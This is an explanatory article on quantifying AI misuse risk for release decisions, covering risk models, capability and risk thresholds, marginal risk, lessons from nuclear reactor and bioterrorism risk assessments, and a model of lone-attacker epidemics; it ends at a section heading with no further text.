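# Estimating the risk of AI misuse for deployment decisions: probabilities, damage and thresholds set in advance

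## Risk estimates and thresholds set in advance

People can use an AI model to do deliberate harm, such as to help prepare a biological attack or break into computer networks. Assessing misuse risk means trying to estimate how much a particular model would add to such harm. Developers and regulators can use these estimates to decide whether a model should be released, and on what terms. The practice is new for AI, but most of its methods come from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where regulators have long set numerical limits on the chance of a serious accident.

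Besides releasing a model or withholding it, a developer can delay it, restrict it to vetted customers, or add safeguards against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or running a classifier that blocks them. Publishing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is the hardest choice to undo, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision as a loop in which the developer estimates the risk, adds safeguards if the estimate is too high, and estimates again. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called the residual risk. It is judged against a limit, which the developer or a regulator can set before anyone has seen the estimate.

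### What can happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be

A risk estimate has to cover what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes this breakdown from the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who published it in 1981. Tests of a model mostly provide evidence about what can happen. A test may show that a model can explain a difficult procedure, and someone might use the explanation to do harm, but the test doesn't measure how many people would try, how many of them would fail at some other step, or how much damage the successful ones would do.

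To fill those gaps an assessor builds a risk model, a description of the steps from a capability to a harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each step. For misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, work with four factors:

*expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

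Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its damage, summed over all outcomes. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual monitoring of AI risk, defines risk as expected harm over a stated period and uses the term "risk budget" for the limits on it.

Take an invented kind of cyberattack, before and after the release of a new model:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
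| Actors | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 18 |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $180 million |

The $100 million is the baseline risk, the yearly risk without the AI assistance under study. Uplift is the increase in attackers' success, speed or reach that AI assistance brings over existing tools. In this example, the uplift consists of more actors and higher odds of success. If the developer has promised to add no more than $50 million a year in risk, the $80 million increase exceeds the limit and the developer cannot release the model as it stands.

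Because the factors multiply, examining them one at a time can mislead. More actors alone would have added $20 million and better odds of success alone exactly $50 million, so either change by itself would have stayed within the limit. Murray and colleagues' method has a related weakness because it treats the number of actors and the probability of success as independent, although they acknowledge that better odds could well attract more attackers.

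The probability that an attack succeeds usually combines the probabilities of several steps. Suppose an attack has four necessary steps, with chances of 50%, 40%, 20% and 50%. Their product is the baseline of 2%. An AI model that raises the 20% step to 30% raises the probability of the whole chain to 3%, whereas adding the same ten points to one of the 50% steps would raise it only to 2.4%. An assessor can therefore use the chain to see where AI assistance would matter most and where a safeguard would be most useful. For steps that depend on one another, or for alternative routes to the same end, Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a probability that depends on the variables feeding into it. Finer steps are easier to estimate individually, but the more narrowly an assessor specifies the route, the more real routes the risk model leaves out.

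### Where the numbers come from

Assessors take some of the baseline figures from incident reports and past cases. Hardly any data exist on how a new model changes those figures, so assessors turn to expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities or quantities from specialists. A Delphi study does this in several rounds, with feedback or discussion between rounds. Some studies also include superforecasters, generalist forecasters chosen for their record of accurate predictions.

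Murray and colleagues represent levels of capability with about five tasks of rising difficulty from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. For each task, they ask specialists how likely an attacker is to complete the step using a model that can reliably do that task but none harder. Each specialist gives a best guess and a credible interval, which consists of a lowest and a highest plausible value and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. The specialists then discuss and revise their answers. A single risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work, and the team has also tried using language models instead of specialists.

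The team tested its reviewers by sending a cybersecurity specialist twelve baseline probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their reasoning. He objected to all three. This suggests that one reviewer was paying attention, but it doesn't show whether the other nine estimates were right. The test also covered only baseline probabilities, for which there is some historical evidence, while the uplift estimates depend much more on judgement.

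The team combines the intervals using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible values for that harm.

### Which value to hold against the limit

A distribution has no single value to compare with a limit. Go back to the invented attack and suppose that the model will certainly bring the number of actors to 1,200, but that its effect on their success is uncertain:

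| Probability | Success rate with the model | Increase in yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | $20 million |
| 30% | 3% | $80 million |
| 10% | 6% | $260 million |

The median increase is $20 million, the mean is $62 million, and the 95th percentile is $260 million. Under a $50 million limit, the model passes if the limit applies to the median but fails if it applies to the mean or the 95th percentile. Under a $100 million limit, it would also pass on the mean but would still fail on the 95th percentile. The same estimates can lead to different decisions depending on which statistic is used, so a dollar limit is incomplete unless it also specifies the statistic.

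The mean corresponds to expected harm. The median is a poor guide to misuse because it doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. If the success rate in the worst case were 20% instead of 6%, the median would not change. A developer that wants a margin of safety can compare a high percentile with the limit, or keep the mean and lower the limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin, and Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out.

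Very different risks can have the same mean. An expected harm of $180 million a year could come from eighteen attacks of $10 million each, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a single attack that costs $180 billion. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that regulators in other industries, at least for deaths, mostly set several pairs of likelihood and severity instead of one expected value. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses, because their intervals cover uncertainty about the average but not the spread of individual outcomes. They would model such losses separately.

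### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and puts extra duties on their providers. Developers can easily measure training compute and forecast it before training starts, but it is only loosely related to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

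A capability threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, beyond which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Testing what a model can do is harder than counting the operations used to train it, but far easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. However, a capability is dangerous only in combination with other factors, such as how many people want to misuse it and how strong society's defences are.

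A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. The $50 million limit above is one example. It applies directly to the risk people worry about, but nobody can yet measure that risk reliably. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the wording should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. A limit that leaves open whether to use the median or the mean would fail that test.

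Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds. According to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), no developer had explicitly stated the risk it would tolerate in terms of probability and severity, so outsiders could only guess its tolerance from its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve company policies and gave one of them 16% for setting a risk tolerance. That policy described unacceptable scenarios and the scale of a severe harm, but the company had not stated the maximum risk it would accept.

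### Direct and indirect use of a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ask how risk thresholds can be used while risk estimates remain so uncertain. A developer can apply a threshold directly by comparing it with the risk estimate for a finished model. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards, then estimates the risk and compares again. A breach could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests, rather than trigger a ban. The estimate can also serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

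In indirect use, the developer applies the risk threshold earlier, when it sets its capability thresholds. With 1,200 actors in the invented example, the increase reaches $50 million at a success rate of 2.5%. Specialists can identify the benchmark task they would associate with that rate, and that task becomes the capability threshold. The developer then checks whether each new model can do the task, without making a new dollar estimate each time.

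One argument for stating limits as risk is that attacks mostly harm outsiders, whose losses a company has reason to neglect, and a risk threshold limits those losses. A common unit such as expected deaths also lets a company apply the same standard to biological and cyber risks, whereas capability thresholds chosen separately may tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates without any threshold would be enough for this. A threshold also ties the estimate to a consequence, so nobody can commission a worrying estimate and then ignore it. It limits the harm without prescribing how to prevent it, which leaves developers free to invent better safeguards. Finally, a company that commits to a threshold in advance cannot wait for the result and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

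Once the threshold is fixed, a company eager to release a model can still skew the risk estimate, which is easy to do when the estimate rests on judgement. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, having regulators check the estimates, and dividing each estimate among people who each judge a single step. Dividing the estimate makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the total, but whoever chooses the steps and the assessors could still influence it.

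The main objection Koessler and colleagues raise to risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable. Past incidents are few, the worst events are rare, and nobody will foresee every path to harm. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about attackers, so the relevant knowledge is split. Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has more consequences than any supplier could foresee or be responsible for. Koessler and colleagues accept this and would apply thresholds to a narrower set of risks, for instance single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream business could be accountable. Thresholds also require value judgements, such as what a life is worth and how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements with every release, without stating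 them.

They therefore advise companies to define risk thresholds, derive capability thresholds from them, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. For now, the risk estimate should inform each stage but not determine it.

This arrangement still depends on an uncertain estimate. If the specialists are wrong about which task corresponds to a 2.5% success rate, the capability threshold is in the wrong place, and the error affects every later test against it. The advantage is that the developer makes this judgement before a particular product depends on it, and can publish it for others to criticise. But someone has to derive the threshold again when there are more attackers or defences improve, because the same capability then carries a different risk.

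### An increase over what?

Absolute risk is the total risk, while marginal risk is the part that one developer's models add to what other available models and tools already create. Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in risk wherever AI worsens an existing danger, provided that the limit is an amount and not a percentage. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

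A model's marginal risk depends on what it is compared with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several comparisons used for AI, including human performance, the models available at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. If a competitor has already released a model that gives attackers the same help as the one in the example, yearly harm is already $180 million before the developer releases its own model, and that model's marginal risk may be close to zero. At least six of the thirteen company frameworks that existed in October 2025 referred to competitors in a similar way. Comparing with competitors makes sense because strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can turn to an equally capable model without them. But it also requires a company to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards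 from outside, which Williams and colleagues doubt companies can do well.

They also worry that small increases in harm could accumulate. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each adds $40 million to the yearly harm that existed before its release. Each stays under the $50 million limit, but yearly harm rises from $100 million to $300 million. Measuring every release against the same early date would reveal the increase, but it would also hold the last developer responsible for the harm the others had added.

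### A fixed limit or a weighing of costs and benefits

A fixed limit applies only to harm, while a cost-benefit analysis weighs that harm against the model's benefits and the cost of further safeguards. A model can therefore pass either test and fail the other. If the invented model brought $200 million a year in benefits, its $80 million of added harm would pass a cost-benefit test but exceed the limit. A product with $5 million of benefits and $40 million of added harm would stay within the limit but fail the cost-benefit test.

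Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits when setting the limit, since an activity that is worth more to society may justify a higher one. That value is hard to quantify. Maritime regulators have used aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, measuring benefit by company revenue, but revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify. With a fixed limit, the developer still has to make an uncertain estimate of harm, but cannot offset a bad estimate with a generous estimate of benefits.

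Many industries combine a fixed limit on risk with a weighing of costs and benefits. Above the limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below it, the operator must bring the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. A safeguard that costs $12 million and prevents $10 million of harm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the operator would probably still have to install it. Critics find the phrase vague, and someone has to decide when a cost is grossly disproportionate. Koessler and colleagues would ideally have regulators set the limits, because regulators have more legitimacy than a company to decide how much risk other people should bear.

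## Two precedents: reactor safety and bioterrorism risk assessment in the United States

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk that accidents at nuclear power plants posed to the public. His team had to calculate the probability of a meltdown, which had never happened in an American commercial reactor of the usual type. The work took about sixty people three years and cost some $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the project in 1975, published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its document number, WASH-1400.

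### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one failure and works forward through what could happen next. Take an invented reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a large cooling pipe bursts. Emergency pumps can still cool the core, but only if they have electricity. Suppose that the power fails 0.2% of the time, and that the pumps fail 1% of the time even with power:

| Power | Emergency pumps | Result | Chance per year |
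|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Work | Core stays intact | About 99 in a million |
| Works | Fail | Core melts | About 1 in a million |
| Fails | Cannot run | Core melts | 0.2 in a million |

The chance of a meltdown from a burst pipe is the sum of the last two rows, about 1.2 in a million per year. Rasmussen's team drew trees like this for many kinds of initial failure and followed thousands of paths through them.

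A fault tree works backward from a failure to its causes, and in this example it would give the 0.2%. The pumps need alternating current to run and direct current for the controls that switch them on. Losing either one stops the pumps, so the two probabilities, 0.1% each, add up to about 0.2%. The plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail, so those probabilities, 2% and 5%, are multiplied to give 0.1%. The analyst keeps going until the tree reaches pumps, valves and switches, whose failure rates are known from industrial records. The analyst can then estimate how often a whole system will fail even if it has never failed.

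Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. If one grid failure in ten comes from a storm that also disables the diesels, the chance of losing both rises from 0.1% to 0.29%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Murray and colleagues use Bayesian networks to model this and other kinds of dependence.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the hundred reactors expected by 1980. They expected most meltdowns to kill nobody, because a disaster also required a large release of radioactivity, bad weather and many people downwind. After calculating 140,000 combinations of these, they estimated that the hundred reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more. They compared this with the chance of a meteorite killing as many people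 in an American town. They said their probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five, and left it to society to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed event trees and fault trees and recommended using them more widely. But they could not tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. They were sure only that its margin of error, a factor of five, was too small, and they declined to suggest a better one.

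They had found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had not counted operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made the estimate too high, but its treatment of common-cause failures may have made it too low. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two reactors had an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated chance of one type of meltdown by a factor of ten, and many of the other 98 lacked it.

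The worst calculation concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. The team estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, starting from about 1 in 10,000 for a single rod. If the rods fail independently, the probability is one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, it is one in a million. The team took these as lower and upper bounds, assumed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and used its midpoint, one in a billion. An ordinary bell curve between the same bounds would have given a probability hundreds of times higher, close to one in a million. The team had no evidence for preferring either curve, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They objected less to log-normal curves where the team had data to fit, because the choice of curve then changed the answer by at most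 a factor of three.

They would have given only bounds for the control rods, and narrower ones, since bounds a million times apart are useless. They also cited a test at a German reactor, which had revealed that its shutdown system would not have worked. Counting this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, they calculated a failure probability four to five times higher than the study's. One failure is limited evidence, but it was observed in a real reactor, whereas the team's figure depended on the choice of curve.

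Much of the damage came from how the NRC presented the results. The executive summary, by far the most widely read part, put too little emphasis on the uncertainty. In a later history, the NRC acknowledged that the summary was written with more confidence than the calculations justified, and that some Atomic Energy Commission officials had wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe. Some readers also mistook the study's medians for means. The median of a log-normal distribution is lower than its mean, so they thought the failure rate was lower than the team had calculated.

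Even the study's defenders conceded that its error bars were too small. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by analysts at Science Applications, a contractor that had worked on the study, estimated that they were too small by a factor of 13 and argued that the study's mean was probably too high by a factor of 12.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, conceded that the peer review had been inadequate, and accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically. The relative figures, which compared the importance of different kinds of accident, proved more reliable. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. In March 1979 a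 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open, coolant leaked out, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling.

### Numerical safety goals

The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the accident made recommendations that led the NRC to set safety goals, according to Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. The NRC issued a first version in 1983, evaluated it and adopted the final policy in 1986. To judge whether plants meet the goals, the NRC uses two numerical objectives:

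- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all the other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that the average American had a 1 in 1,600 chance of dying in an accident in 1969. At that rate, the first objective allows a reactor to add a risk of about 1 in 1.6 million per year. Although the objective is a percentage, it works much like a fixed amount, because it is a percentage of the large and fairly stable risk from all other accidents, not of the small risk from reactors. This largely avoids Koessler and colleagues' objection to percentage limits. But the objectives limit the risk to a person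 or a nearby population, not the number of deaths in one accident. A plant near a city and a plant in the desert could both meet them, even though a meltdown near the city might kill far more people.

The NRC used the goals mainly to shape the guidelines its staff follow when deciding whether existing plants need safety improvements. The goals were not regulations, so missing one did not in itself put an operator in breach. For everyday use, the staff also adopted a simpler benchmark, a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. This benchmark serves much the same purpose as the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues would derive from risk thresholds for AI.

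### The bioterrorism assessment and the attacker who adapts

Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of their calculations because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence, and Lewis and colleagues agreed that this was proper. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the US government still wanted such estimates. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk to help officials decide which defences to pay for. The analysts used a large event tree that ran from the terrorists' choice of agent and target to the outcome of the attack. Specialists supplied the probabilities for the branches, including those for the terrorists' choices.

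The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). The reviewers found mathematical mistakes that had corrupted the results, probability models that were needlessly complicated, and far more detail than the data could support. They advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected these faults.

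Their central objection was to treating terrorists' choices as random events. A valve doesn't fail more often because engineers have strengthened the pump next to it, but a terrorist who sees that the government has prepared for one kind of attack can choose another. Suppose that specialists give terrorists an 80% chance of choosing agent A and a 20% chance of choosing agent B, and that the government then stockpiles a vaccine against A:

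| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being chosen | 80% | 20% |
| Expected deaths without the vaccine | 1,000 | 900 |
| Expected deaths with the vaccine | 100 | 900 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine reduces expected deaths per attack from 980 to 260. If the terrorists notice the vaccine and switch to B, expected deaths fall only to 900. The vaccine then prevents 80 deaths, but the estimate from the event tree is 720, so officials might buy it instead of a defence that works against both agents.

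The reviewers recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent opponents who observe the defences and pursue their own aims. In such a model, the government moves first, the attackers respond with the option that serves them best, and chance still determines whether an attack succeeds technically. The analyst asks what terrorists want, know and can do, rather than asking specialists how often terrorists would choose a given agent.

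That information is also scarce. Real attackers don't always find their best option, because some know little about the defences or stick to familiar methods. In the example, the estimate is 260 deaths if the attackers ignore the vaccine completely and 900 if they respond to it perfectly. An official could reasonably use the two figures as a range.

The reviewers also wanted the department to stop normalising its results, that is, to stop expressing the risk from each agent relative to the others. A defence that halved the risk from every agent would have left these scores unchanged. Relative scores also can't show whether a risk exceeds a limit on absolute risk.

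### The case for and against putting numbers on attacks

A fault tree works because it gets down to parts with known failure rates. An analyst who breaks an attack into steps may find records for some of them, such as how often a laboratory procedure fails. But there is no comparable record of how often people will decide to attempt mass murder with a new technology, so specialists have to use their judgement. Lewis and colleagues defended the use of judgement in reactor studies by pointing to horse racing, where the odds match the results remarkably well in the long run. But bettors see thousands of races and learn from the results. Lewis and colleagues also warned that judgement could go badly wrong where nobody had any experience at all, and there is almost no experience of large biological attacks.

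One reply, which Koessler and colleagues also make about value judgements, is that a company releasing a model has treated the risk as acceptable whether or not it states a number. Stating the number lets other people challenge it. Lewis and colleagues noticed that the control-rod calculation caused the most uproar because it was so well defined mathematically. On vaguer questions, each side told the other it was wrong, and neither could prove it.

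A chain of probabilities can also show where two people disagree. Suppose one specialist puts the yearly chance of a successful attack at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000. If both think an attempt has a 10% chance of success, they disagree only about the yearly chance of an attempt, which the first puts at 1 in 100 and the second at 1 in 10,000. Intelligence about possible attackers might settle that disagreement, but more laboratory tests of the model would not. Without the breakdown, the two could argue at length about the model's abilities.

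Precise-looking numbers can mislead, as those in the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study did. Giving a range instead of a single figure helps, but the range Rasmussen's team gave was too narrow. Even a range that reflects the full uncertainty can leave the decision open if the limit falls inside it.

Semi-quantitative methods avoid some of this false precision by sorting risks into bands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. A grid is good enough for deciding which risks to examine first, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a new model could add a great deal of risk without moving the danger into a higher band.

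Missing scenarios are harder to deal with, because an estimate built from a list of scenarios leaves out the harm from any that nobody thought of. The reactor analysts had some protection because a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, and they understood the physical ways that could happen. They still could not prove that their list was complete, and Lewis and colleagues doubted that the analysts had been right to treat fires and earthquakes as negligible. The serious harms from misuse of a general-purpose AI model do not all depend on a single physical event, as large radioactive releases depend on the fuel melting.

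### Carrying the methods over to AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Chloé Touzet and colleagues, compares how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations use risk models. They found that all five sectors combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the event they guard against. American reactors, for example, must have emergency cooling that can cope with a break in the largest coolant pipe. A requirement like this gives some protection even if the probability estimates are wrong.

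AI developers can't easily offer comparable guarantees. They produce a model by adjusting billions of numbers to fit data, so unlike engineers who design a reactor part by part, they have no blueprint from which to deduce what it will do. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be verified mathematically. Such systems would help most with harms that come from the model's own behaviour. Even if a model were guaranteed never to give certain answers, an attacker could still misuse it by combining harmless answers with knowledge from elsewhere.

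Touzet and colleagues also find that most published estimates of AI risk cover only what a model can do, and that quantitative studies tend to neglect dependence between events. Just as one storm can knock out both a reactor's grid power and its backup diesel generators, one leaked technique might get past several AI safeguards at once. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates would then make the whole system look much safer than it is. As one possible arrangement, they suggest that regulators require developers to model such dependencies, have independent experts audit the results, and compare them with a risk threshold before allowing deployment.

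*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the missing scenarios. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past losses counts only the first group. The paper proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process regularly so that the estimates cover more of the catastrophes that nobody had imagined before.

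The proposed scheme is modelled on terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional radioactive bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner and the wind direction. The insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered in the affected area, and they did not have to estimate how likely the attack was. Underwriters in the proposed scheme would also have to estimate that likelihood, and their records are much less useful for doing so.

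The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model in which events arrive at random and each causes a random loss:

*total loss over a period = loss from event 1 + loss from event 2 + … + loss from the last event in the period*

The mean of this total is the expected harm for the period. The simplest form of the model keeps the rate of events constant, so neither past attacks nor new defences affect the chance of the next attack. The National Research Council's reviewers rejected a similar assumption for bioterrorism. Carpenter and colleagues extend their approach to risks that change over time, but a rate that changes independently of the defences still does not represent an attacker who watches them and responds.

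They want the scenario writers and underwriters to remain independent of each other, and the scenarios to describe in detail the causes and what might limit the damage. Independence should make it easier for an underwriter to call a frightening scenario implausible, and they expect the process to curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency. Detail gives underwriters something concrete to assess, but each added detail makes a scenario less probable, even though psychologists have found that it can make the scenario seem more believable. Underwriters who assess a single vivid scenario may therefore overestimate its probability, while the total still omits any scenarios nobody has written down.

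## A model of lone-attacker epidemics

Suppose a test finds that an AI model's help raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus in a laboratory by ten percentage points. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate how much that help would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic. Righetti is a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Anthropic has since cited his risk model.

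The model's attackers are individuals, or groups of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic means an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups, laboratory accidents and agents that don't spread from person to person, such as anthrax. He therefore suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

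He chose epidemics because few other attacks could kill as many people, though biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. He chose lone attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference.

Three barriers keep such attacks unlikely. The attacker has to identify a virus that would spread widely among people. Making the virus takes laboratory skills that people usually learn through long practice. The attacker also has to plan the attack and obtain materials without anyone noticing.

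### The six parameters and their evidence

The model multiplies six parameters:

*expected deaths per year = number of people (A) × laboratory success (L) × operational success (O) × share who try each year (R) × chance of an epidemic (E) × deaths per epidemic (D)*

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups: people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

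The number of people (A) is based on some of the best data. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Righetti counts 16 years' worth, because the field used to be smaller and old skills go out of date. He assumes that 60% of these people have enough money, and that the world has 3.5 times as many of them as the United States. This gives roughly 90,000, which he raises to 150,000 after checking it against private estimates. The same method gives about 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others.

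Laboratory success (L) is the share of people who could make a virus about as complex as influenza if they had a working laboratory and the police left them alone. It depends on how long they keep trying. In an example from Righetti, ten people would work on a weapon for a month, but only two would continue for three months. The chance of success is 10% after one month and 50% after three, so on average 1.8 of the ten succeed. If AI lets people do three months' work in one, all ten have a 50% chance, and on average five succeed.

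He estimated how quickly real attackers would give up using 13 case studies of plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 14 case studies of lone attackers who mostly used explosives, and a survey of specialists and superforecasters. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions. He concluded that about half of attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would reach three months and 8% would reach a year.

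The specialists disagreed strongly about the chance of succeeding at the laboratory work. The twelve specialists whom Rose and colleagues consulted in 2024 gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters implied only about 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for STEM graduates, after allowing for those who give up. Most of the graduates who succeeded would be among the few who persisted for a year or more.

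Righetti also borrowed error rates from other skilled work. If a procedure has 14 hard steps and an expert fails each of them 3% of the time, about as often as surgeons make serious errors, the chance of completing all 14 is 65%. Other error rates gave experts anywhere from a 9% to a 97% chance, so this check rules out very little. He settled on a 20% chance of success for people with doctorates, 1% for STEM graduates and about 0.1% for everyone else. His 90% credible interval for STEM graduates is 0.1% to 4%.

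Operational success (O) is the share of people capable of the laboratory work who would also manage to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, escape detection and release the virus. To estimate it, he relied on reference classes, which are sets of comparable past events. In one database, individuals who sought a biological weapon succeeded in obtaining one in 10 of the 48 cases. Plotters injured or killed the American president in 2 of 32 assassination plots, and thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 elaborate heists.

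These comparisons suggest about 20% for an ordinary novice. Righetti raises the figure because anyone who has managed the laboratory work is probably unusually capable, and multiplying two averages would miss that connection. It isn't clear how far he raises it, because the chapter's text gives 50%, the table below it 26%, and the executive summary 33%. The 26% is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the table's range of 10% to 70%. For people with doctorates he uses about two-thirds.

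The share who try each year (R) is the share who spend at least a month trying to make a virus that would cause an epidemic. Public records show 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024, and about half of those whose education is known had a degree. Applying that fraction to all 13 cases and dividing by about 21 million STEM graduates and 30 years gives about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year.

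For a second comparison, Righetti used plots to assassinate American presidents, but his chapter and appendix give different rates. The appendix gives about one plot per 400 million people a year, which matches 32 plots since the Second World War among an average of 175 million adults. The chapter gives 32 per 400 million, or about 0.1 per million, which looks like a slip. His estimate for STEM graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between the two comparisons as the chapter presents them, but above both once the second is corrected.

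He does have a reason to estimate more than the recorded cases, since many plots never become public. Public records show about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. The survey respondents also gave much higher values for R than he did, but he gave their answers less weight because some, such as one person in a thousand, seemed absurd. He uses 0.3 per million for people with doctorates, since they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed, and 0.01 per million for everyone else.

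Righetti estimates the chance that an attack causes an epidemic (E) by multiplying three probabilities: a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. The survey was little help because respondents split into two camps on whether a suitable design exists. He relied heavily on private conversations and withheld the details because they could help an attacker, so outsiders can't check this parameter the way they can check the others.

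Righetti based his estimate of deaths per epidemic (D) on the record of natural epidemics. He chose 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on how he treats the worst cases. Most of his sources imply an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but this falls to between 400,000 and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

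### The "AI Lab and Ops Coach" threshold

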